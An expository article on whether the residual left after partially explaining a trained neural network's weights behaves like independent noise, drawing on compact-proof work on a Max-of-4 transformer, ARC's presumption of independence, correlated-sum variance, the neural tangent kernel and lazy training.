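# Does gradient training leave the unexplained part of a network's weights random-like or correlated?

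## What is leftover weight noise, and why might it be treated as random?

Leftover weight noise, or the residual, is what remains of a trained neural network's weights after subtracting the part that an explanation of the network accounts for. There is nearly always a residual, because explanations of networks are nearly always partial. Researchers commonly treat it as random, meaning that it consists of many small, unrelated numbers whose effects mostly cancel when the network adds them up. If that is correct, they can calculate a good deal about a network from a partial explanation. But it may be incorrect, because gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all modern networks, can make small, coordinated changes to millions of weights, and effects that share a direction accumulate instead of cancelling.

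### Weights, layers and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of numbers called weights, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. A network with one hidden layer computes W₂φ(W₁x), where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and φ is the nonlinear function. A common φ, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies MLPs in which every layer has the same width n, so each matrix holds n² weights, or 65,536 at a width of 256.

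Before training, a computer fills the matrices with random numbers. Wu and colleagues draw each weight separately from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance 2/n, a standard choice that keeps the typical size of the outputs steady as the network gets wider.

Training then changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on some data. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone moved a little. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights at once, each by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. A trained weight is therefore its random starting value plus the sum of many small corrections, all computed from the same data.

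### The residual depends on the explanation

Suppose someone has an explanation of what a trained matrix W does. From the explanation they can write down a simpler matrix S, the structured part, which ought to do the same job. Whatever S misses is the residual R:

W = S + R

The residual R is just W − S, so it can be computed for any explanation S, good or bad. If S = 0, the whole matrix is residual. If S = W, there is no residual, but the "explanation" just repeats the matrix. Different explanations of the same matrix leave different residuals, and a better explanation found later will move some of R into S. So we have to choose an explanation before we can answer whether the "noise" in a network is random.

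Once training stops, R is a fixed table of numbers, so it is not random in the everyday sense. Calling it random-like means that, for the question at hand, it behaves as independent random numbers of the same size would.

### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example small enough to follow in full. They trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task called Max-of-4. Given 17, 5, 60 and 22, a working model outputs 60. Each model has a single layer and about 8,300 weights, and each was trained from a different random starting point. Their average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs was 0.9992.

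The models work in two steps. In the attention step, the network gives each of the four numbers a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to one, with larger shares for higher scores. It then copies the numbers towards the output in proportion to their shares. The scores come almost entirely from a 64-by-64 table, the query-key matrix, which has a row for each number that can stand in the last position (the query) and a column for each number that can receive a score (the key). This table is the product of four smaller matrices, and gradient descent adjusts those matrices rather than the table itself.

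Gross and colleagues took the table's singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with a strength called its singular value. The first singular value was about 7800 and the second about 13, a ratio of roughly 620. The first piece has nearly identical rows, and the entries in each row rise steadily from small numbers to large ones. So a number's score depends on its size and hardly at all on the query. Each step up, such as from 59 to 60, multiplies the attention share by about 3.4, and the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

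In this explanation of the query-key matrix, S is the first piece and R is everything else. With a ratio of 620 to 1, ignoring R seems especially easy to justify.

### Why a proof has to expect the worst

Gross and colleagues did not want to ignore it, because they wanted to prove theorems of the form "this model's accuracy is at least b". For Max-of-4, one can run the model on every input, which takes about a minute. But Jason Gross told Filan (2025), in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP, that the same check for the largest of twenty numbers would take roughly as much computing as training OpenAI's GPT-4. A proof that uses the explanation can be far shorter because S is so simple, but R makes such a proof difficult.

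A theorem has to hold whatever R contains, so the prover must assume that any unexamined part has the most damaging values possible. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation (an ablation overwrites part of a network to find out what it contributes). If N small errors, each of size ε, all have the same sign, they add up to Nε, which is the worst case. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about √N·ε. For a million errors, the two figures differ by a factor of a thousand. The true total may lie anywhere between them, and even a slight tendency for the errors to share a sign raises it, but the prover must still assume Nε. When matrices multiply, as the four behind the query-key table do, the pessimism compounds because the worst output of one matrix becomes the input to the next.

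Gross and colleagues measured R directly in one Max-of-4 model. They removed the leading pieces from each of the four matrices, multiplied the four remainders together and found the largest difference between two entries in the same row, which is the most the leftover can shift one number's score relative to another's. It was just under 1.85. On the same scale, increasing a number by one makes a difference of about 7, so the leftover does little harm. But multiplying out the matrices is the heavy computation that a short proof is supposed to avoid, and the bounds available without it are much larger.

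| Way of bounding the leftover score difference | Figure |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them, then bound the rest row by row | 7.94 (5.67 after removing more leading pieces) |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | about 43 |
| Bound row by row, with no matrices multiplied together | about 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2732 |

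Scores span only about 440 from 0 to 63, so with a bound of 2732 a prover cannot rule out that the model attends more to 0 than to 63. Mathematicians call such a bound vacuous because it is true but excludes nothing. A bound of 97 is about the score difference between numbers fourteen apart, so it still covers inputs whose largest number leads the others by a wide margin. By a rough count, 37 percent of inputs qualify, and Gross and colleagues could guarantee an accuracy of about 0.32 with this method, which takes little compute. They did worse on the direct path, a part of the model that bypasses attention. When they bounded its leftover from singular values alone, the guaranteed accuracy was 0.0000034, or about 57 inputs out of 16.8 million, although the same models get 99.92 percent of inputs right.

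Gross and colleagues found several proof techniques that tighten some of these figures, but they suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors don't compound. Gross gave Filan a comparison from geometry. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but proving this for a particular set requires checking every pair, which means about 50 million checks for 10,000 directions.

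### Presuming independence instead

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped to fund the Max-of-4 work, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes heuristic explanations as an alternative. A heuristic explanation is an argument that gives an estimate of a network's behaviour from its weights. It may rest on unproved default assumptions, and it stays open to revision. The main default assumption is that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out.

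Mark Xu of ARC described the presumption of independence to Filan in an earlier interview. The rule estimates the average of a product A × B by multiplying the average of A by the average of B, which is exactly right if A and B are independent. If someone then points out that A and B tend to rise together, adding their covariance, which measures that tendency, makes the estimate exact again. Xu expects the rule to do fairly well on networks with fresh random weights, where the correlations have no reason to be mostly positive or mostly negative. But it can fail even on a simple product. If A averages zero, the rule gives zero for the average of A × A, although the true average is positive unless A is always zero.

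For the residual, the presumption means using √N·ε where a prover would use Nε. ARC tried this approach on the Max-of-4 transformer, approximating the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds. This is only mildly encouraging, because a guarantee has to err on the low side and an estimate does not, so we would expect the estimate to be closer. ARC's calculation also very roughly follows one of the longer proofs, which keeps the query-key table whole, so it provides little evidence about whether the four leftover matrices are independent of one another.

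Estimates of this type depend more on the presumption about R than testing does. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the default guess for a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred sampled inputs. Sampling now gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate, deduced from the weights without assuming that unseen inputs resemble sampled ones, stays very close to 0 until it includes a reason, in the weights, for all those 1s. So if the presumption about R is wrong, more test results will not by themselves correct the estimate, and a person or an algorithm has to find the correlation.

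Number theorists have long reasoned by similar defaults. The Liouville function λ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The values are fully determined, but ARC's 2026 overview of its research treats them as coin flips to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion of them. ARC distinguishes two assumptions behind this estimate. The first, which mathematicians can prove, is that +1 and −1 are equally common in the long run. The second is that the values at different numbers are unrelated. Under both assumptions, the sum of the billion values should be roughly √(2³⁰), or about 33,000, in size, and their average should lie within a few hundred-thousandths of zero.

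For the second assumption, ARC relies on the Riemann hypothesis, which its overview still treats as unproved but which has since become a theorem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had proved it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the total of λ up to N grows more slowly than any power of N above the square root, as a total of coin flips would. The presumption is therefore sound for averages over long stretches of numbers. But the values of λ are not fully independent, because λ(mn) always equals λ(m) × λ(n), so anyone who knows λ(2) and λ(3) also knows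 λ(6). The same fixed list of numbers can therefore be random-like for a question about sums even though it is completely predictable for a question about products.

### Four meanings of "random"

People who call a residual random may have in mind any of four properties, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

People who call leftover weight noise random may mean that a histogram of its entries is bell-shaped. This is easy to check, but it is a weak test because a histogram doesn't show where each entry sits in the matrix. Sorting a random matrix's entries from smallest to largest would make it highly ordered without changing the histogram.

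In Max-of-4, Gross and colleagues found nearly bell-shaped histograms for all four leftover matrices, but the histograms did not reveal a measurable departure from randomness. When they replaced the entries with random draws of the same size, a hundred times over, the combined error averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The trained leftovers give 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. The errors were larger where the query and the key were both large numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that this comes from the data, because when the largest of four random numbers is high, the runner-up tends to be further behind, so a small error there matters less. This is one statistic from one small model. Treating the leftovers as random was still a much better guess than the worst-case bounds, since the trained error is only about 40 percent above the random average, while the bounds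 overshoot by factors between 3 and about 1,500.

A stronger property is that the entries are uncorrelated, so knowing one entry doesn't help a linear rule predict another. The sorted matrix fails this. But this property only describes a single matrix, and networks multiply matrices together. Suppose the residual in one layer is a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix R of independent entries, and the residual in the next layer is R with its rows and columns exchanged. Each would pass any test of randomness applied to it alone. In their product, though, every diagonal entry is a sum of a thousand squares, which can't cancel, so it is about thirty times larger than a typical entry off the diagonal.

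The estimates require the leftover weights to be independent of the data and the other layers. A residual affects the output through a sum of products, each a leftover weight times a number from the previous layer, and this sum cancels reliably only if the signs of the weights are unrelated to the signs of the numbers they multiply. The weights don't have to follow a bell curve; entries of +1 and −1 chosen by coin flips cancel just as well. Wu and colleagues study a case where independence holds by construction, because the weights are independent Gaussian draws and the inputs are drawn separately. They prove that in wide networks their method, cumulant propagation, which carries summary statistics from layer to layer, can reach a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. Even in this case, the result concerns the average error over all draws of the weights, so the error for an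 individual network could be larger.

In the fourth meaning, which comes from cryptography, a residual is random if no efficient test finds any structure in it. A good cipher's output is highly structured in the sense that it depends on a short key, yet nobody without the key can tell it from coin flips in a reasonable time. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe any program, including a neural network, can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading the scrambled version reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. A residual of that kind would pass every practical test, but it might also hold some behaviour that appears on one input in 10³⁰. Nobody would see that behaviour in testing, and an estimate based on the presumption would leave it out. Nobody knows how to prove in general that structure is absent, so ARC hopes to search for structure thoroughly enough to make the conclusion robust.

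At initialization, a layer's weights are independent of the data and of the other layers because they are drawn before the network has processed any data. The first step of gradient descent can break this independence. The correction to a weight is the product of the input to that weight and an error signal passed back through all the later layers, so every correction depends on the data and on the rest of the network's weights.

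## How small a correlation is enough to matter?

A correlation too small to notice between any two weights can still change the likely size of a sum of thousands of them, because every pair affects it. Ten thousand weights form about 50 million pairs. The weights start out independent, but once training has correlated them, we have to judge the correlation against the number of weights being added.

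### The variance of a sum

Take N terms, each with mean zero and variance one, and suppose that every two of them have correlation r. In a network, a term would be one leftover weight multiplied by the number it receives from the previous layer. Because the mean is zero, the variance of the sum is the average of its square. Multiplying out the square gives N squares, which average 1 each, and N(N − 1) products of different terms, which average r each. The variance is therefore

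N + N(N − 1)r = N(1 + (N − 1)r)

For N = 10,000, the formula gives these values:

| Correlation r | Variance of the sum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 19,999 | about 141 |
| 0.01 | 1,009,900 | about 1,005 |
| 1 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |

The top row shows the sum growing as √N, as it does when the errors are unrelated, and the bottom row shows it growing as N, which a prover has to assume. A correlation of 0.01, which most statisticians would ignore between two variables, makes the sum ten times larger than it would be if the errors were independent. The variance doubles when (N − 1)r reaches 1, so correlations of order 1/N matter, or about one in a million for a sum of a million terms.

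For networks with correlated Gaussian weights, *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (2023) splits each weight into a shared part and a private part. It writes the weight as √r·ν + √(1 − r)·ψ, where ν is the same for a whole group of weights and each weight has its own ψ. When N such weights are summed, the shared parts add up to about N√r, while the private parts partly cancel and contribute about √N. At r = 0.0001, the shared part is only 1 percent of the size of a weight, but over 10,000 weights the shared parts contribute as much as the private parts.

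The formula also holds for unequal correlations if r is their average over all pairs. Large positive and negative correlations therefore have no net effect if they average to zero. The average can't be far below zero when N is large, because a variance is never negative. This means r is at least −1/(N − 1), the value at which the terms cancel completely.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), an earlier paper from ARC, expresses the presumption through joint cumulants, of which covariance is the simplest. Presuming independence means setting each covariance to zero, which drops N(N − 1)r from the variance. For 10,000 terms at r = 0.0001, each omitted covariance is tiny, but there are almost 100 million of them. ARC gives a small example, the logical circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), whose inputs are three coin flips. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so presuming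 that the brackets are independent gives a probability of 1/16 for the whole circuit. The correct probability is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both brackets.

Researchers have sometimes assumed that trained weights are independent because they had no good way to check. *A Probabilistic Approach to Neural Network Pruning* (2021) makes this assumption on the grounds that trained weights stay close to their random starting values, and that there is no well-accepted measure of how close to independent they are. But weights that stay close to their starting values can still be correlated enough to matter. If training moves each of 10,000 weights by 1 percent of its typical size, and the resulting effects all have the same sign, the total shift is as large as the typical random sum.

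We have some direct evidence about which kind of growth occurs in real networks. A trained matrix is W₀ + ΔW, where W₀ is its starting value and ΔW is the change made by training. It multiplies x, the list of n numbers arriving from the previous layer. As the network gets wider, each entry of ΔW·x grows like √n if ΔW is unrelated to x, and like n if the two are aligned. Theory predicts alignment, but *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) pointed out that few people had measured it during training.

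Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, measured how well the weight change ΔW aligns with its input x in transformers of several widths. They took the ratio of the size of ΔW·x to the largest output ΔW could produce from an input the same size as x. This ratio should not depend on the width n if ΔW and x are aligned, and should fall like 1/√n if they are unrelated. The ratio tended to fall over about 2,000 batches of training, but it depended only weakly on width, which is much closer to the prediction for alignment. This evidence concerns the whole of ΔW, so a good explanation might still account for the aligned part and leave a residual that behaves like noise.

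### A shift hidden in a million weights

Correlations of this size are important but hard to find. Suppose we take a million independent standard Gaussian weights, choose a pattern of plus and minus signs, one per weight, and move each weight by 0.005 in the direction of its sign. Each weight changes by only half a percent of a standard deviation, which is too little to notice in any individual weight.

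Someone who knows the pattern can multiply each weight by the sign the pattern assigns it and add up the results. Before the shift, this sum has mean zero and standard deviation √1,000,000 = 1,000. The shift adds 0.005 a million times, or 5,000, which is five standard deviations. If the signs match those of the numbers from the previous layer, the network itself computes this kind of sum.

Someone who doesn't know the pattern might check the total squared size of the weights instead. Before the shift, this is about 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of √2,000,000, or about 1,414. The shift adds 1,000,000 × 0.005² = 25, plus a cross term that is typically about 10 in either direction. A change this small compared with the standard deviation is almost undetectable.

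A better test wouldn't help much. In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) studied shifts of size A in unknown directions among p Gaussian measurements. They proved that when every measurement shifts, all tests become no better than a coin toss as p grows if A²p/√p goes to zero. In the example this quantity is 25/1,000 = 0.025. The theorem describes the limit as p grows, but a standard bound applies directly to the example's million weights. If the signs are random and the tester sees only the weights, the chi-squared distance between the shifted and unshifted cases is cosh(0.005²)^1,000,000 − 1, or about 0.0003. No test can then distinguish the two cases correctly more than about 50.5 percent of the time.

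Shifts can be large enough to matter but too small to show in the total squared size over a wide range, which widens as the number of weights grows. A shift of 1/√N per weight, or 0.001 here, moves the sum along the pattern by one standard deviation. The total squared size moves by a comparable amount only when the shift nears N^(−1/4), or about 0.03, which moves the sum along the pattern by about 32 standard deviations.

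Arias-Castro and colleagues note that a shift of a given total squared size is hardest to detect when it moves all the entries by about the same amount. Suppose each of a million weights shifts by 0.01, for a total squared shift of 100. Putting that whole total in one weight would shift it by 10, which would be easy to spot because the largest of a million standard Gaussian draws is only about 5.

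A pattern that matches a residual is evidence of correlation only if the pattern comes from somewhere else, such as the data or another layer. If the pattern is just the sign of each weight in the residual, every term is positive, and the sum comes to about 798 standard deviations even for pure noise. Even when the pattern does come from elsewhere, about one in 3.5 million unrelated patterns will reach five standard deviations in the predicted direction by chance, so such a result is weaker evidence after a search through millions of candidates.

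Watermarking is a practical case where knowing a pattern makes it possible to detect. *GaussMark* (2025) describes adding a small secret list of Gaussian numbers, the key, to some of a language model's weights. Someone who holds the key can then test whether the model produced a piece of text. According to *MarkTune* (2025), the test measures how well the key aligns with the model's gradient on the text. The key is independent noise by construction, so a histogram of it would show no pattern, but someone who has the key can detect its effect on the text.

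Something close to the sign pattern also occurs in trained models. In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) took the changes that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular use, had made to a language model and kept only the sign of each one. They then multiplied all the signs in a matrix by a single number, the average size of the changes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the chatbot Llama 2-7B Chat scored 22.7 percent, against 13.6 percent for the model before fine-tuning. With the simplified changes it scored 18.3 percent, or 20.2 percent after Liu and colleagues adjusted the one number per matrix. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) allows a separate number for each row or column, and its compressed models slightly outscored the full fine-tuned ones on average over five other benchmarks. Much of what fine-tuning adds can therefore survive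 as equal-sized steps in a chosen pattern of signs, although these experiments don't show whether the steps are small enough to escape detection.

### Two layers that look random separately

One layer's residual can line up with another's. Let A and B be the residuals of two neighbouring layers, each an n-by-n matrix whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/n. The trace of BA measures how closely they match. It is the sum of n² products, each an entry of A times the entry of B with row and column swapped.

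If the input x has uncorrelated entries of variance one and there is no nonlinear function between the layers, the trace of BA is the average dot product between x and the output BAx. It therefore measures how much of the input the pair of residuals passes straight through.

If A and B are independent, each product has mean zero and variance 1/n². The trace is the sum of n² such products, so it has variance 1 and is typically about 1 in size at any width. But if B is the transpose of A (A with its rows and columns exchanged), each product is a square that averages 1/n, and the trace is about n. At a width of 1,000, the trace is then about 1,000 instead of about 1, even though each matrix alone is still pure noise.

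A match much weaker than an exact transpose is enough to matter. If mirrored entries have correlation ρ, the trace averages ρn, which reaches one standard deviation when ρ = 1/n. With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.005, the trace averages 5, or five standard deviations. This is the million-weight example with the million entries of A in place of the signs.

The calculation depends on knowing which entry of A to compare with which entry of B. *Testing correlation of unlabeled random graphs* (2020) studies two symmetric Gaussian matrices when the order of the rows and columns in one of them is unknown. In the limit of large matrices, a correlation ρ can be detected if nρ² is more than 4 log n, and below that no test does better than guessing. For n = 1,000 the boundary is at a correlation of about 0.17, over a hundred times the 0.001 that shifts the trace by one standard deviation. The test that works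 above this boundary has to search over orderings, which is intractable in the worst case. Network researchers have an easier problem, because the wiring between layers fixes at least part of the matching.

*The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models* (2025) studies a related problem in which two noisy matrices each contain a hidden signal, and the signals are correlated. Whether the paper's algorithms can find the signals depends jointly on the strength of each signal and the correlation between them, so testing the matrices one at a time discards part of the evidence.

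### What measures of a single matrix miss

Tests on single entries or single matrices can show that a residual isn't random, but they can't establish that it is unrelated to the data or to the other layers. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) demonstrates this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Altaf added a random change to each matrix of the base model, equal in size to the change made by post-training. The effective rank, a measure of how many directions a matrix uses, moved by only 0.5 percent, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 5 percent. The real change moved the effective rank by 0.13 percent and produced a working assistant that scored 64.5 percent.

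Altaf also tried a change with exactly the real singular values but random directions, and the model scored 5.8 percent. Since the size and singular values were the same, the difference in score must come from how the directions fit the rest of the network and its inputs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Path Not Taken* that singular values can stay nearly constant while a model improves through reinforcement learning. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning changed directions far more than singular values.

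In these results, independent changes to every matrix were enough to ruin the model, even though such changes partly cancel, while the coordinated change left it working. Independent noise can therefore do more harm than a correlated change, and the effect of a correlation depends on what it lines up with.

In another experiment, Altaf trained a model to prefer the better of two answers, then repeated the training with the labels swapped in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the properly trained model chose the better answer 65 percent of the time and the control 51 percent. The stable rank of a weight change, which is lower when a few directions dominate it, was 0.053 and 0.055 of its maximum for the two models, against 0.436 for noise. Stable rank easily distinguished both changes from noise, but it could not distinguish the model that had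 learned the preferences from the one that hadn't. The leading directions of the two changes overlapped about as much as those of two runs on the correct labels, so they didn't distinguish the models either.

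## Can training store what it learns in tiny coordinated changes to every weight?

In a wide enough network, training can store everything it learns in changes too small to notice in any single weight. We assumed the hidden sign pattern among a million weights, but gradient descent creates a similar pattern at every step. It changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the output, so the effects of all the changes have the same sign and add up.

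### One training step with 10,000 neurons

Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and a single output:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x)

Neuron i has a list of incoming weights wᵢ and one outgoing weight aᵢ. Suppose all the weights start as independent standard Gaussian draws, φ is the ReLU, and the input x has length 1. At the start, the n terms have unrelated signs, so their sum is about √n in size, and the factor 1/√n brings the output to order 1.

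Now suppose the output for x is too low by 1. The derivative of f with respect to aᵢ is φ(wᵢ·x)/√n. With a learning rate (the multiplier that sets the step size) of 1 and the usual squared-error loss, gradient descent changes the outgoing weight by

Δaᵢ = φ(wᵢ·x)/√n

For n = 10,000, this change is typically about 0.007, less than one percent of the weight. When the network computes its output, it multiplies Δaᵢ by φ(wᵢ·x)/√n again, so the change adds φ(wᵢ·x)²/n to the output. Squares can't be negative, so none of these contributions cancel. The average of φ(wᵢ·x)² is 1/2, so the 10,000 contributions add up to 1/2. The changes to the incoming weights add another 1/2 in the same way, through the squares of aᵢ. Together, the changes raise the output by 1, which removes the error. If they had the same sizes but random signs, the output would typically move by only about 0.02.

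If x is a list of 100 numbers, this network has 1.01 million weights, and the root-mean-square change per weight is 0.001, far too small to show in the total squared size of the weights. The change doesn't show in the singular values either. Those of the incoming weight matrix start between about 90 and 110, and the step adds a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is about 0.7, so none of them can move by more than that.

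The same arithmetic applies to deeper networks. A matrix between two hidden layers has n² weights, and each moves by about 1/n. Each neuron's input then changes by about 1/√n, and the n neurons together change the output by an amount of order 1.

### The neural tangent kernel

The calculation above assumes that the derivatives stay the same while the weights move. This is nearly true, because each neuron's input changes by less than one percent. In the example, the prediction is off by only about 0.002. If the same holds throughout training, we can replace the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

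f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The approximation is linear in the weights but can be a complicated function of the input. Training is called lazy when the network stays close to this approximation. The forum post *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* explains that lazy training amounts to solving a set of linear equations, with one equation per training example and one unknown per weight.

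The neural tangent kernel describes how learning on one input affects the output on another. It multiplies the two inputs' derivatives weight by weight and adds up the products:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

If the output at x′ is too low by 1, a step with learning rate η raises the output at x by ηΘ(x, x′). For very wide networks like the one in the example, Θ is 1 when the two inputs are the same, about 0.16 when they are perpendicular, and 0 when they are opposite.

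The formula takes only a few lines to derive, but *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that it looks hopeless to use, because the kernel is a sum over all the weights, changes as they change, and depends on their random starting values. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that these difficulties disappear as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, because the kernel approaches a fixed formula and stays constant during training. They also observed that the change in each hidden neuron shrinks to zero in this limit, while the collective change remains large enough for the lower layers to learn.

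*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the assumptions besides width behind theorems like this one, including particular scaling factors in the network and infinitesimally small learning steps.

### Why scale matters more than width

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that lazy training isn't specific to wide networks, or even to neural networks. Suppose a model's outputs start near zero, and we multiply them all by a large number α. Each weight now has α times as much effect, so the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to fit the same data. Over so short a distance, the derivatives hardly change. Chizat and colleagues measure this with the ratio

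κ = ‖h(w₀) − y\*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

where h(w₀) is the starting output, y\* is the target, and Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Training is lazy when κ is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the outputs by α multiplies both kinds of derivative by α, so κ falls as 1/α.

In a network with one hidden layer, how far the weights must move during training depends on the factor that multiplies the sum over the n hidden units. With a factor of 1/√n, κ shrinks as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. With a factor of 1/n, training doesn't have to become lazy, because the weights must move by order 1 to change the output by order 1, even when all n effects share a sign. Two networks of the same width can therefore store what they learn in very different ways, depending on this factor.

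### Two kinds of correlation

Shem-Ur, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective on Parameter-Space Symmetries*, looked for the reason that some learning systems behave linearly. The ICLR 2026 conference lists this work as *Weak Correlations as the Underlying Principle for Linearization of Gradient-Based Learning Systems*. Shem-Ur and colleagues expand the change in the output during one training step into a series:

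- The first term multiplies the gradient by itself, which gives the tangent kernel.
- The next term combines the second derivatives with two copies of the gradient.
- Later terms use third and higher derivatives in the same way.

They call these sums derivative correlations, because each measures how well the list of first derivatives matches a list of higher ones across all the weights. They prove that, with a small enough learning rate, training is approximately linear if and only if all the correlations with higher derivatives are weak at initialization. For wide networks, the departure from linearity shrinks like 1/√n. Their bound also covers stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step, as long as the linear model approaches the target exponentially fast.

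The theorem is about correlations between derivatives, although the title of the conference version might suggest that lazy training leaves the weights nearly uncorrelated. The correlation of the gradient with itself stays at order 1 however wide the network is, and all the learning comes from it. In the one-step example, this correlation is the sum of n squares, each about 1/n in size. The terms with second derivatives are about n^(−3/2) each, so even if all n of them had the same sign, they would add up to only about 1/√n. Weight changes can therefore line up closely with the data even when derivative correlations are weak.

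### What happens if we treat the changes as noise

An explanation of a lazily trained network has to include the tiny weight changes, because they contain what the network has learned. In the trained example, the histogram and singular values of the weights look random-like, but replacing the weights with fresh Gaussian ones of the same size would give a network that has learned nothing. Similarly, an estimate that leaves the changes in the residual and assumes the residual is independent of the data would predict a learned effect of about zero, when the true effect is 1.

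Keeping the changes and redrawing only the starting weights also fails, although the starting weights really were independent random numbers. In the example, the changes would then raise the output at x by about 0.16 instead of 1. They would raise it by the same amount for every other input of length 1, so nothing specific to the training example would survive. Each change fits the particular starting weights of its neuron, so those weights can't be replaced with other random numbers, even if they look perfectly random.

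*ISO* (2026) provides further evidence that changes in singular values can account for little of what a language model learns. The experiments used models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. Restoring the original singular values while keeping the trained directions preserved most of the gains. Combining the trained singular values with the original directions did not produce comparable gains.

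### Directions that training leaves alone

We have good reason to expect much of the randomness to survive, because gradient descent moves the weights only along directions that affect the training loss. We can make this exact in lazy training, where every step is a weighted sum of the starting gradients of the outputs on the training examples. Chizat and colleagues note that the linearized path stays among the weights that such sums can reach. With 1,000 training examples and 1.01 million weights, training can move the weights along at most 1,000 directions. The coordinates along the remaining 1,009,000 keep their starting values. If a question about the network depends only on those coordinates, the presumption of independence is about as safe as it was before training.

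Counting directions helps less when there is a lot of data. Developers usually train language models on more tokens (pieces of text) than the models have weights, so the examples could in principle affect every direction, though not equally. For the infinite-width limit with squared-error loss, Jacot and colleagues found that the error shrinks separately along each principal component of the kernel. After time t, a fraction e^(−λt) of the error remains along a component of strength λ. At t = 5, training has removed 99.3 percent of the error along a component of strength 1, but only 0.5 percent along a component of strength 0.001. Directions therefore matter to the loss to different degrees, which depend on how long training lasts.

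Most networks train with more than plain gradient descent, and the common additions affect the argument differently. Momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next, does not weaken the argument, because a sum of earlier gradients still lies in their span.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The untouched coordinates all shrink by the same factor, so they remain as random as they were. If that factor reaches e^(−5), less than one percent of their starting size is left. But by then the network has moved far from its starting point, and the linear approximation around that point may no longer hold.

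Adaptive optimizers are a more serious problem. Adam, for example, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its usual size. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) describes early training with Adam as roughly following the sign of each gradient entry, so a weight with almost no effect on the loss moves about as far as one with a large effect. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, about 36 percent of the squared length of such a step is at right angles to the gradient. That part of the step hardly affects the loss on the current data, but it is not random, because the data determined the step's signs. Adam can therefore add structure to the weights in directions that lowering the loss did not require.

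Malladi and colleagues derived a modified kernel for this early phase, which pairs one input's gradient with the signs of another input's gradient. They also cite a result that, when the batches of data are large, no kernel can describe Adam in general, including late in training.

Even with plain gradient descent, it is hard to know which questions are unrelated to the loss. The kernel between two inputs has to be near zero, and a difference in subject matter doesn't guarantee that. In the 10,000-neuron example, correcting the output for one input by 1 still moves the output for a perpendicular input by 0.16.

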